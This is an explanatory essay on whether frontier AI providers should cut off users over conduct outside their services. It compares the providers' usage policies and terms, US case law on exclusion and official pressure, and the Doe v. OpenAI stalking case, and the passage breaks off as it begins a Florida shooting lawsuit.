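# Should Frontier AI Providers Cut Off Access Based on Conduct Outside Their Services?

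## What it means to cut off access, and what the rules say now

A frontier AI provider is a company that offers access to one of the most capable AI models, through an app such as ChatGPT or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok) sell or give away such access, and each can also withdraw it. A cut-off is either a suspension, which is temporary, or a ban, which has no end date.

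Providers mostly cut people off for what they do with the models, such as writing malware or planning an attack. But a provider may also learn about a customer's conduct elsewhere, for example that prosecutors have charged the customer with a violent crime or that a rival company has banned them. Whether the provider should act on such knowledge is an open question. One answer is that it should judge only what people do on its own service. Other answers are that it should act on serious outside evidence, verify users' identities and give verified users more access, or exchange warnings with competitors.

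### From flag to ban

A provider that objects to a request usually just refuses it. Account-level enforcement is different because it affects everything the account holder might ask for afterwards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* distinguishes the two by stating that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

OpenAI described its own procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), a statement about violence and ChatGPT. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Some risks become visible only over a long conversation or across several, and OpenAI reports that it has improved ChatGPT's ability to detect these.

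A trained human reviewer then considers the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying the intent behind it. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it up for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may be about to commit violence.

Reviewers can make a false positive, treating a harmless user as dangerous, or a false negative, treating a dangerous user as harmless. A crime novelist who loses an account over a fictional murder plot is a false positive. "Dangerous" here has to mean likely to do harm using the model, because cutting off access can remove only that danger. A provider that lowers its threshold for action will usually make fewer false negatives and more false positives.

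When a reviewer finds a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI mentions no milder penalty in the statement, but Anthropic says it may warn users, slow down or cap their requests, limit what they can do, or suspend them before it resorts to termination.

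A few cases go to the police. OpenAI first investigates further using structured criteria, and notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. It keeps the criteria flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means or date to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) reserves a broader right to report information about users to law enforcement at the company's sole discretion.

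Every step OpenAI describes follows from something the user did in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not list court records, news stories or tips from other companies as part of this process, although the terms "blocklists" and "other monitoring systems" are vague enough to include them.

### Four grounds for a cut-off

On-service conduct is what a user does with the provider's own products, even if the effects occur elsewhere. For example, someone who has a chatbot draft threatening letters and then mails them has misused the chatbot.

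Outside conduct is anything a user does other than through the provider's products, and it comes in two kinds that need separate treatment. Some of it is linked to the service, meaning there is reason to think it makes harmful use of the model more likely. A conviction for running a ransomware gang is clearly linked when the person applies for a model that is good at writing code. Other conduct, probably including a drunk driving conviction, has no obvious link. A language model is such a general tool that, with some imagination, one can connect almost any bad act to it, so a rule that requires a link needs to specify how strong the link must be.

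The remaining ground is a user's status, regardless of conduct. Age is the most familiar case. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) sets a minimum age of 13, while Anthropic admits only adults. The nationality of a company's owners is a newer and more contentious case.

### Rules about use

All the major providers publish a list of forbidden activities, and these lists deal almost entirely with conduct on the provider's own service. The current version of Anthropic's took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic writes in it that the policy "focuses on how our products and services are used". Under nearly every heading, from weapons to election interference, the prohibitions follow the words "using our products or services to". The policy prohibits using Claude, Anthropic's model, to track a person without consent, but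 it has no rule against stalking someone by other means.

Anthropic's newest prohibition, added in the November update, also applies only inside the chat. It bars sustained and needless cruelty toward the models themselves, which extends the policy to conduct with no human victim. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that the company intends the rule only for extreme cases. Anthropic can also loosen its rules for some customers, through contracts with certain governments or verification programmes for fields such as cybersecurity.

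The competitors' lists have much the same form. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, lists things "you cannot use our services for". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies only to users' interactions with its generative AI, and Google looks for violations using automated systems and human review. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits using the service or its outputs for illegal or abusive activities, explicitly including stalking.

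### What the contracts add

Besides agreeing to the lists, users accept general terms when they open an account. These terms leave providers much more discretion, and how much more can depend on a single word.

Under the OpenAI terms in force since January 1, 2026, the company may suspend or terminate access after a breach, to comply with the law, or if it determines that "Your use of our Services could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The word "could" means that OpenAI need not wait for harm. Because the clause concerns "use" of the services, outside conduct can count under it only as evidence of what the person may do with ChatGPT, which comes close to requiring a link to the service.

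OpenAI's usage policies reserve a broader right to withhold access where OpenAI reasonably believes this is necessary "to protect our service or users or anyone else". The clause, which already appeared in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), doesn't mention use of the service. But withholding a chatbot from someone protects other people only if the chatbot would have played some part in harming them. On a fair reading, then, the clause also requires some link between the service and the harm, though OpenAI alone decides whether one exists. European users have slightly more protection, because the version for them that ConductAtlas quotes requires OpenAI to make its determinations "acting reasonably and objectively".

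Google's general terms base penalties on a person's conduct rather than their use of Google's products. As ConductAtlas quotes them, Google may suspend access or delete a whole Google account if it reasonably believes that "your conduct causes harm or liability to a user, third party, or Google". The examples that follow include hacking, phishing and harassing, none of which requires a Google product. The rules of conduct in an archived January 2022 version of Google's *Terms of Service* also name "harassing or stalking others". Taken literally, the current clause would let Google act against somebody who stalks a neighbour in person. The clause is limited by its present tense, which fits an offence from ten years ago badly, and by the requirement that Google's belief be reasonable. But the penalty can be far heavier than losing a chatbot, since the same account may hold a person's email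 and photographs.

SpaceXSI claims the widest power of the five. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, let it end a consumer's access for any reason, including business and financial reasons, "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". It could therefore cut someone off for outside conduct, whether or not that conduct is linked to its services, or simply because it dislikes them.

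Anthropic's consumer terms allow nearly the same thing, though less prominently. The two main grounds for ending access without notice are a breach of the terms and a legal obligation, but Anthropic may also terminate a paid subscription "at any time for any other reason", with a refund for the unused part. A clause on changes to the service also allows it to suspend or discontinue anyone's access. Anthropic has the most explicit focus on use of any of the companies, but its terms would still let it drop a paying customer because of a newspaper article.

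Whether conduct counts as outside a provider's services depends on which services the provider owns. The passage of Meta's general terms that ConductAtlas quotes allows Meta to disable accounts for legal reasons and for repeated breaches of its terms and policies, "including in particular the Community Standards", which govern what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Because Meta owns those sites, a post there is on-service conduct for Meta but outside conduct for OpenAI. Two providers could therefore apply the same principle to the same post and reach opposite results. Meta's AI products also have separate Meta AI terms.

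Businesses that build on the models get more warning, but their access is not much more secure. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, grounds for suspension include misuse by the customer or its users, legal prohibition, and a material rise in the cost of providing the service. Either side can also end the contract for convenience, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprises similarly lets the company end the contract with 30 days' notice and a refund of unused prepaid fees. SpaceXSI normally gives a business at least two business days to fix misuse before suspending it, but not when the activity is illegal. In May 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a new clause in the terms for Meta's Llama API, a service for developers, that permits suspension on a reasonable belief of a violation or to protect "integrity", a word the tracker calls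 vague.

### Exclusion by status

Anthropic departs most openly from its focus on use when it excludes customers because of their status. Its Supported Regions Policy lists the countries where it offers its products, and people elsewhere may not use them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the exclusion to any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations in which such owners hold more than half, directly or indirectly. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access even if it has never sent Claude an improper request. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called the new rule the first formal and public prohibition of its kind by a major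 US AI company.

Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could use Claude to help build military applications or train a competing model. A provider would use the same form of reasoning to ban a person over outside conduct linked to the service. In both cases, a fact from outside the chat makes misuse more likely, so the provider acts before any misuse occurs. But the rule applies to a whole class of companies, and no member of the class needs to have done anything.

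Sanctions law leads to other exclusions of this type and leaves providers little choice about them. Anthropic bars people on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and OpenAI bars use of its services in embargoed countries or for their benefit.

The table sets out the grounds that each company's consumer texts permit.

| Provider | On-service conduct | Outside conduct | Status |
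|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breach of the terms or Usage Policy | Not named, but a paid subscription can end for any reason | Age, region, ownership, sanctions |
| OpenAI | Breach, or use that could cause harm | With a link, as evidence of risky use or where protection requires it | Age, embargoes, trade restrictions |
| Google | Material or repeated breach | Conduct that causes harm or liability, with or without a link | Where the law requires it |
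| SpaceXSI | Breach, risky use, or an earlier removal | Any reason the law allows | Age, or any reason the law allows |
| Meta | Repeated breach, including of the Community Standards | Not named | Where the law requires it |

The companies have reserved the power to act but have published no rule for using it, so a user cannot learn from any of these texts how a provider would weigh an arrest, a conviction or a ban by a rival provider.

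### Three users

Three invented people make the gap easier to see.

Suppose prosecutors have charged A with stalking, but A's chats are innocuous. The charge concerns outside conduct, and its link to A's use of the model is debatable. A stalker might ask a chatbot to find an address or to write messages under a false name, but A has asked for nothing of the kind and has not been convicted. Anthropic would find no breach of its Usage Policy and would have to rely on its right to end a subscription for any reason. OpenAI would need to infer A's likely use of ChatGPT from the charge. Google could act most directly, if it reasonably believes the accusation. Even if A is guilty, a ban would be a false positive in the sense that matters to a provider if A would never have used the model for stalking.

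One company banned B for writing malware with its model, and B now wants an account with a second provider. The malware was on-service conduct for the first company and is outside conduct for the second, but it is still closely related to the second company's service, which offers the same sort of tool. None of the five providers names a competitor's ban in these texts as a ground for denying access. SpaceXSI excludes people it has removed from its own service, and Anthropic lists its rule against evading bans under abuse of its own platform. The second provider would probably not know about B's history unless the first shared it.

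C posts extremist material on social media and asks a chatbot about microbiology. The posts may well be lawful, and a biology student could have asked the same questions. Anthropic forbids using Claude to make a biological agent more lethal or more transmissible, which is very different from asking how bacteria grow. Any suspicion comes from combining the posts with the questions, and the providers differ in how easily they could do that. If C logs in to Grok with an account on X, the social network, SpaceXSI may bring C's post history into the Grok account, so it could already have both. Meta could see both if C posts on Facebook and uses Meta's chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to search for the posts or wait for someone to tell them. A reviewer who saw both might decide that the posts don't justify a ban but are a good enough reason to read C's next question carefully.

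## The case for judging only what people do on the service

The simplest way to treat A, B and C is to look only at how they use the model. A keeps the account unless the chats break a rule. The second company lets B in and watches what B does there, and C's posts do not count against C. A provider that follows this rule can still be strict, even banning someone for a single request. It gives up only the power to exclude people for conduct that did not involve its product.

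### What a provider is in a position to know

A provider has a record of what a user asked and what the model answered. Its reviewers can compare that record with a published rule, and if the user appeals, both sides can argue about the same text.

The provider has no comparable evidence of outside conduct. To act on the stalking charge against A, it would have to establish that the person in the court file is the account holder, and a name and an email address don't prove that. It would also need to know exactly what prosecutors allege, whether they later dropped the charge, and how A responds to it. It can't summon witnesses. Whoever reported A might be a victim or an abusive former partner who wants A to lose a useful tool. Staff trained to read chats have no particular skill at telling these apart, and they would probably rely on a news story or the bare fact of the charge.

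Providers also make mistakes about their own logs. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a 2026 California lawsuit, a woman whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her claims that OpenAI banned him and later reversed the ban. A company that misjudges the evidence it holds is unlikely to do better with a police report from another state.

This argument is much weaker for convictions than for accusations. Employers and landlords don't investigate crimes either. They rely on criminal records because a court has already established what the person did, and a provider could do the same. The provider would still have to decide whether the conviction makes harmful use of a chatbot more likely, which the court never considered.

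### Punishment and prevention

Courts hear the accused, apply a standard of proof and set a penalty that fits the offence and is usually temporary. A provider's ban is indefinite and may need no reason. Banning someone who has served a sentence adds a penalty that no judge imposed, and a provider that bans someone awaiting trial acts before anybody has tested the evidence.

A provider would answer that it is preventing harm rather than punishing, and in some cases that would be true. If so, it should be willing to restore the account on learning that the person posed no risk with the model. A provider that would still refuse, because the offence was repugnant or because journalists might ask about it, is punishing the person or protecting itself.

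### Telephones, libraries and clubs

A club can reasonably turn away a man with a history of violence because the other members would have to sit next to him, but a chatbot's users never meet. In that way a provider is like a telephone company, which sells a line to a convicted fraudster even though he might use it for fraud, because he will mostly use it for ordinary calls. Some people want the law to treat AI providers as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms.

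Libraries are a closer comparison in some ways, since people use both libraries and chatbots to find things out. In 2008 Albuquerque barred registered sex offenders from its public libraries. A federal appeals court ruled against the city in 2012, in *Doe v. City of Albuquerque*, because the ban burdened the right to receive information and the city had offered no evidence to justify its breadth. As a public body, Albuquerque had constitutional duties that OpenAI does not. Still, the case shows the problem with excluding a whole class of people from a general source of information because some of them might misuse it.

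The comparison with a telephone company fails in one important respect, because a chatbot can help write a threat and adapt its help to the person asking, whereas a telephone line only carries the threat. An AI provider therefore has more responsibility than a telephone company for what people do with its product. That is a good reason to supervise use closely, but a weaker reason to screen people before they have asked for anything.

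### Who may order an exclusion

American law treats a ban very differently depending on who orders it. The First Amendment restricts government, so a private company does not violate it by dropping a customer on its own initiative. If a legislature, an official or a court orders the same ban, the order has to satisfy the Constitution. A company acting on its own still has to respect its contracts and discrimination law, but courts have given platforms broad freedom to remove what users post.

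*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) is the Supreme Court's main decision about barring people from online services because of past crimes. North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that allow children to join. Years after pleading guilty to an offence against a 13-year-old, Lester Packingham wrote a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket, and the state convicted him for it. Prosecutors did not claim he had contacted a child online.

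All eight justices who took part voted to strike down the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, assumed that the law was neutral about the content of speech. But even a neutral law may not restrict much more speech than its purpose requires, and this law cut people off from news, job advertisements and political debate. Kennedy was also troubled that it applied to people who had completed their sentences. He added that a state could pass narrower laws, for example against contacting a minor or using a website to gather information about one. Such laws, like a use-only rule, would govern what a person does on a site rather than whether he may enter it. Three justices agreed with the result but thought that Kennedy's broad language about the internet would make sensible restrictions harder to defend.

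Officials can also cause an exclusion without ordering one. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the list. One distributor stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor was formally free to ignore the notices.

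In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to financial companies. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked, but she could not use her regulatory power to make other companies punish it for its views.

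The law therefore depends on the difference between persuasion and coercion, which the technology blog Techdirt traces from *Bantam Books* to the Court's more recent cases. Coercion by officials is a current problem. In April 2026, Techdirt reported a ruling that former Attorney General Pam Bondi's demands for platforms to censor speech violated the First Amendment. In June, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced the JAWBONE Act, a bill against such pressure.

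One of the better arguments for judging only use is that it helps providers resist pressure from officials. Suppose a sheriff asks a provider to drop a local activist who faces a minor charge. If the provider acts on outside conduct at its own discretion, it has no principled ground for refusing, and nobody else may learn of the request. A provider with a published use-only rule can reply that it will review the activist's account and nothing else. An official could still press the provider to change the rule, but that is harder to do quietly.

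### A court-ordered ChatGPT ban

On April 13, 2026, California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one man's accounts suspended until a further hearing on May 6. The plaintiff, Jane Doe, had asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that a judge can grant before a full hearing.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, examined the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. He has no constitutional objection to OpenAI choosing to ban the man, but he reads *Vullo* and *Bantam Books* to mean that an order compelling the ban would raise First Amendment issues. He asks whether a court could likewise make Google close someone's Gmail account because its owner had probably used it for a crime. An email account also carries a great deal of lawful speech, and most people would want to know more before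 agreeing to such an order.

Volokh is also concerned about procedure, because the man was not a party to the lawsuit and so could not argue for his own access. In an earlier Volokh Conspiracy post, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, Volokh noted that Doe's lawyers did not address the man's speech rights in their motion. According to Volokh's research assistant, who followed the hearing, the judge did not discuss them either. OpenAI's lawyers did raise them, citing *Packingham* and arguing that a block on using ChatGPT for any purpose was far too broad.

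*Packingham* fits the case only partly. North Carolina's law covered everyone on a register and every site of a certain kind, for as long as they stayed on the register, whereas Kahn's order covered one man and one company for about three weeks. *Vullo* also differs, because Kahn was responding to alleged threats and harassment rather than to an opinion. Volokh accepts that such an emergency order may be justifiable, especially where a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. He questions whether a judge can impose it in a separate case without hearing from that person.

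Courts have also not settled whether using a chatbot counts as speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticised a trial court's "unduly narrow and dismissive approach" to the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Volokh's argument depends less on the answer than FIRE's does, because his concerns the user's own ability to create speech with the tool.

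The court extended a ban without hearing from the man it affected, which is a problem for the argument that exclusion should be left to the courts because they hear the accused. OpenAI's appeal process, whatever its faults, at least lets the user make submissions.

### The FTC's inquiry

Since 2025, powerful people in Washington have objected to companies punishing users for what they do elsewhere, though their complaint has mostly been about politics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry in February 2025. In its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship*, the FTC asked how platforms deny or degrade service because of users' speech or affiliations, and specifically whether they had done so "in response to users' off-platform activities". It also asked whether users had received notice and a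 meaningful chance to appeal. The request did not name AI providers, but its definition of a platform included "other internet services", which could cover a chatbot.

Gilman (2025) pointed out in *Antitrust at the Agencies* that the FTC's request for comment was not a law-enforcement investigation. The agency received more than 3,000 comments. According to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), the FTC then investigated whether YouTube had broken its own policies when it suspended users, and by the end of August 2026 it was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit. Some career staff privately disagreed with filing it, and there is little precedent for such a case. The reported investigation also concerns how YouTube handled content on its own service, so it would not test the question about off-platform activity.

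In the FTC's letter to PayPal (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned the company about customers who allegedly lost access because of their political or religious views. He objected that the activity behind such decisions almost always had "no logical connection to, or material bearing on, their commercial relationship" with PayPal. This objection is narrower than a rule against considering any conduct outside the service, because it leaves room for a company to act on outside conduct that does bear on the relationship, such as a fraud conviction when the company is a payment processor.

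Ferguson relied on two legal theories, deception and unfairness, which would affect AI providers differently. A company deceives consumers if it tells them one thing about its policies and does another. A provider that advertised a use-only policy and then banned people over news reports could be vulnerable on this ground. SpaceXSI has promised its users much less, since it reserves the right to end access for no reason. A practice can be unfair even if the company disclosed it, but the FTC would have to show that it caused a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighed the practice's benefits. That would be difficult to show for users who can switch to a rival chatbot in five minutes.

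Critics doubt that the FTC is defending users impartially. In October 2025 an appeals court upheld an injunction protecting Media Matters, a media watchdog, from an FTC demand for its editorial materials (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). And when Ferguson warns a company that it may face an investigation over which customers it drops, an official is again using regulatory power to influence a private decision about speech, even if the aim is to keep people on the service.

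### The debanking order

President Trump made the same complaint about banks in an executive order of August 7, 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). He objects to banks closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank dislikes for political reasons. Under the order, banks are to base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" instead.

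Trump gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the risk that a customer will embarrass the bank, from the guidance they use to examine banks. Vullo had invoked this risk in her letters about the NRA. Lenders in the government's small-business programmes had 120 days to find and reinstate customers they had unlawfully dropped.

This order has led to much more than the FTC's inquiry has. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted a rule ending the use of reputation risk as a separate factor in supervision. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The head of the OCC said that regulators and banks had too often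 used reputation risk as a pretext for decisions unrelated to a bank's safety. In June the three agencies reissued 15 guidance documents without the term.

The OCC also reviewed the nine largest national banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. It released preliminary findings in December 2025 (OCC, 2025) and a fuller report in October 2026. According to the agency's summary, carried by Newsroom America, all nine banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that disadvantaged people because of their views or lawful business.

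The OCC's findings are contested. The experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the October report and defended reputation risk as a real concern for banks. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation*, a legal commentary, observed that the earlier findings left out the regulators' own role. Many of the practices the OCC now condemned appeared consistent with what its examiners had previously expected of banks.

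None of these rules applies to AI companies, and the comparison with banks is imperfect, because it is much harder to live without a bank account than without a chatbot. But AI providers share a motive that the order identifies, which is to avoid bad publicity. After a violent crime, a provider may want to tell reporters that it has banned the suspect, even if the suspect never misused the model. A use-only rule would prevent the provider from banning anyone for that reason alone.

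Trump's standard would not produce a use-only rule. A bank can make an individualised, risk-based decision about a customer convicted of money laundering, even if the laundering took place at another bank. Under the same standard, AI providers could not ban C for lawful political posts, but they could probably refuse B, and A's case would depend on how much risk the charge implied. Ferguson and Trump both object to exclusion over beliefs and lawful activity. Anyone who wants providers to ignore serious crimes too would have to rely on the arguments about competence and courts.

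### When a victim writes in

Suppose a woman sends a provider screenshots of threats, a police report and the name of the man she says is stalking her. A provider that judges only what people do on its service could not ban him on that evidence alone. But a reasonable version of this position would let it treat her message as a reason to read the man's chats. If he has used the model to find her address or to write to her under a false name, the provider can ban him the same day for breaking its rules.

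On this reading, the case that seems most damaging to the position does little to weaken it. Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce the harassing material. She needed OpenAI to act on her report, and if her allegation is right, its own records gave it sufficient grounds to do so without a court or a theory about outside conduct.

Reading someone's chats because a stranger has complained about him is still a consequence of outside conduct, though, and a serious one if he has confided in the chatbot about his health or his marriage. A defender of the position has to accept this intrusion, perhaps limiting it by requiring evidence before anyone reads the chats. The chats may also reveal nothing useful, because the man may have used another account or made requests that look innocent on their own, such as asking for the opening hours of the gym she attends.

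Waiting for a court is realistic only in some of these cases. The cover sheet of the *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026) dates the complaint April 9 and the hearing April 13, and the judge ruled that day. That was fast, but Doe had lawyers, the man had been under arrest as early as January, and she says the harassment had gone on for months before that. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, although Doe says she had reported him earlier. The court therefore extended a suspension that OpenAI had already imposed on its own, and a victim without a lawyer could not count on getting even that extension.

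Courts can act more quickly by issuing an emergency protective order, which Doe also obtained. Judges often grant these orders after hearing only the person who asks for protection, so a provider that relied on one would again be acting on evidence the accused has had no chance to contest. It would at least be relying on a judge's assessment rather than its own.

Defenders can reply that courts matter mainly when the logs contain nothing incriminating, and that a ban achieves least in those cases. If A has never tried to use the model for stalking, taking it away may not make A's victim safer. She needs the police and an order that keeps A away from her. The provider can keep refusing harmful requests from A, as it does for everyone else, and can ban A at the first real attempt.

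The reply is persuasive when the first attempt is likely to fail or do limited damage, but much less so when a single useful answer could contribute to many deaths and the model doesn't always refuse when it should. Under a strict use-only rule, a provider that learned a new customer had been convicted of trying to make a nerve agent would still have to open the account, and could act only on what the customer then did with it.

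## The case for acting on serious evidence from outside

Few people would want a provider to open an account for someone convicted of trying to make a nerve agent. They would object because the provider would be supplying the tool despite knowing something that makes catastrophic misuse more likely, and their objection would have little to do with punishment.

On this view, a provider that knows a user is dangerous should stop supplying a tool that could help the user do harm, however it learned this. It may learn from its own logs, a conviction, a protective order or a victim's report. The outside sources can be better evidence than the logs, since a careful attacker tells a chatbot very little. The provider doesn't have to run background checks on everyone, but it must review serious evidence it receives and decide whether to act, even if the events happened outside its service.

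A man who lends a ladder to a known burglar can't excuse himself by pointing out that nobody has used this ladder in a burglary yet. AI providers have a somewhat stronger defense because their models can refuse harmful requests. How much that helps depends on how reliably the models refuse and whether anyone at the company notices when they don't.

### What happened in Doe v. OpenAI

Doe's ex-boyfriend is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. She alleges that after months of heavy use of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Most of what follows comes from *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint her lawyers at Edelson PC filed on April 9. Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers worked from documents the man sent her and from emails to OpenAI on which he copied her, so their quotations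 from OpenAI's emails are more reliable than their description of the chats.

Around August 28, 2025, OpenAI told the man it had found "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and was deactivating his account. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day after what it called a careful review. It told him it would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised and restored his access, writing that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

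The original flag may have been wrong, although Doe's lawyers treat its reversal as the crucial mistake. The man later sent OpenAI a list of his papers, and several were about babies suffocating in the womb because of their mothers' sleep apnea. One title put the number at 400 million a night. A classifier could plausibly mistake such material for plans for mass killing. The lawyers also cite a chat called "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning, but Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that it concerned the same medical theory. If so, the reviewer may have been right that the man was not making a weapon but missed that he was harassing someone.

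Within days the man gave OpenAI evidence of the harassment himself. In one of his emails asking for his paid subscription back, he linked to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe, under her full name, on her truthfulness and other traits. He also wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them. Doe alleges that staff treated his emails as a login problem and restored the subscription.

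Doe wrote to OpenAI on November 13, 2025, asking it to permanently ban a man she called her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She gave his name and email address and wrote that for seven months he had used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and managers. A support agent replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it, but she says she heard nothing more.

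According to Doe, the man then began to threaten her. On December 31 he left a voicemail suggesting she might not walk away "with your legs intact", and used ChatGPT to encode a menacing message that he sent to her and her family. On January 6 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility.

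On April 8, 2026, the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release because the state had failed to move him from jail to the facility in time. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the account was active and unrestricted until the lawyers demanded action, and OpenAI agreed on April 9 to suspend it pending a full review.

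OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, as soon as it heard of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe received in November, unless OpenAI was referring to the man's arrest and release. In a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), the company said that "with current information" it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. Whichever date OpenAI first heard of the situation, it suspended a user after lawyers told it about events outside ChatGPT, although its published procedure doesn't mention suspending users on that basis.

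Judge Kahn's restraining order of April 13 kept the account suspended and required OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs within four days, Bloomberg Government reported. The logs may protect her more than the suspension does, because they could show what the man was planning and support a request for a further protective order. Doe had also wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to return and to alert anyone else his chats put at risk.

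### Negligent entrustment

The first claim in Doe's complaint is negligent entrustment, an old rule against handing things to people who are likely to misuse them. The usual example is giving car keys to a drunk friend. American judges often follow the version in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by legal scholars and practitioners. A chatbot fits some of the rule's elements better than others.

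First, the defendant must supply a thing for someone else to use. Judges developed the rule for physical objects such as cars and guns, and might not extend it to an online service. But an AI provider has more control than someone who lends a car, because it supplies the model again with every answer and can stop at any time. Doe's lawyers emphasise this power to suspend, restrict or restore an account.

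The recipient must also be likely to use the thing in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. This test is demanding, since a drunk driving conviction from ten years ago doesn't alone make someone likely to crash a borrowed car.

The supplier must know about the danger or have reason to know. Outside conduct can create a duty because it doesn't matter how the supplier learned of the danger. If I have watched a friend drink all evening, I can't defend lending him my car by saying that he has never driven *my* car drunk. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a man who had gotten drunk elsewhere and who then shot his former girlfriend.

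Having reason to know is different from having a duty to find out. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), the plaintiffs argued that a car rental company should have searched a customer's driving record, which would have revealed drunk driving convictions. A California appeals court held that inspecting the licence was enough. By analogy, OpenAI would not have to search court records for its users' names, but it would have to consider a court record that somebody sent it.

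Finally, the misuse must cause physical harm, and Doe's claim looks weakest on this point. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, Volokh doubts most of her claims will succeed, because her injuries, though serious, appear to be purely emotional. He adds that courts have generally rejected negligence claims over the content of speech, as when plaintiffs blamed a video game for murders committed by a 14-year-old. He thinks Doe might do better suing for defamation over the false reports, which she has not done. But he accepts that the law on AI output is too new to predict with confidence.

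Doe's lawyers relied on ordinary negligence when they asked for the restraining order. They argued that California law already requires people not to expose others to unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct, and that suspending one account would cost OpenAI nothing. The second claim is nearly true, but it leaves out what the user loses. A company that considers only its own costs will ban too readily, because a lost subscription is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

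### What OpenAI knew in Florida

On April 17, 2025, a student named Phoenix Ikner killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Nobody in the litigation disputes the physical harm, but OpenAI disputes that it could have known of it in advance.

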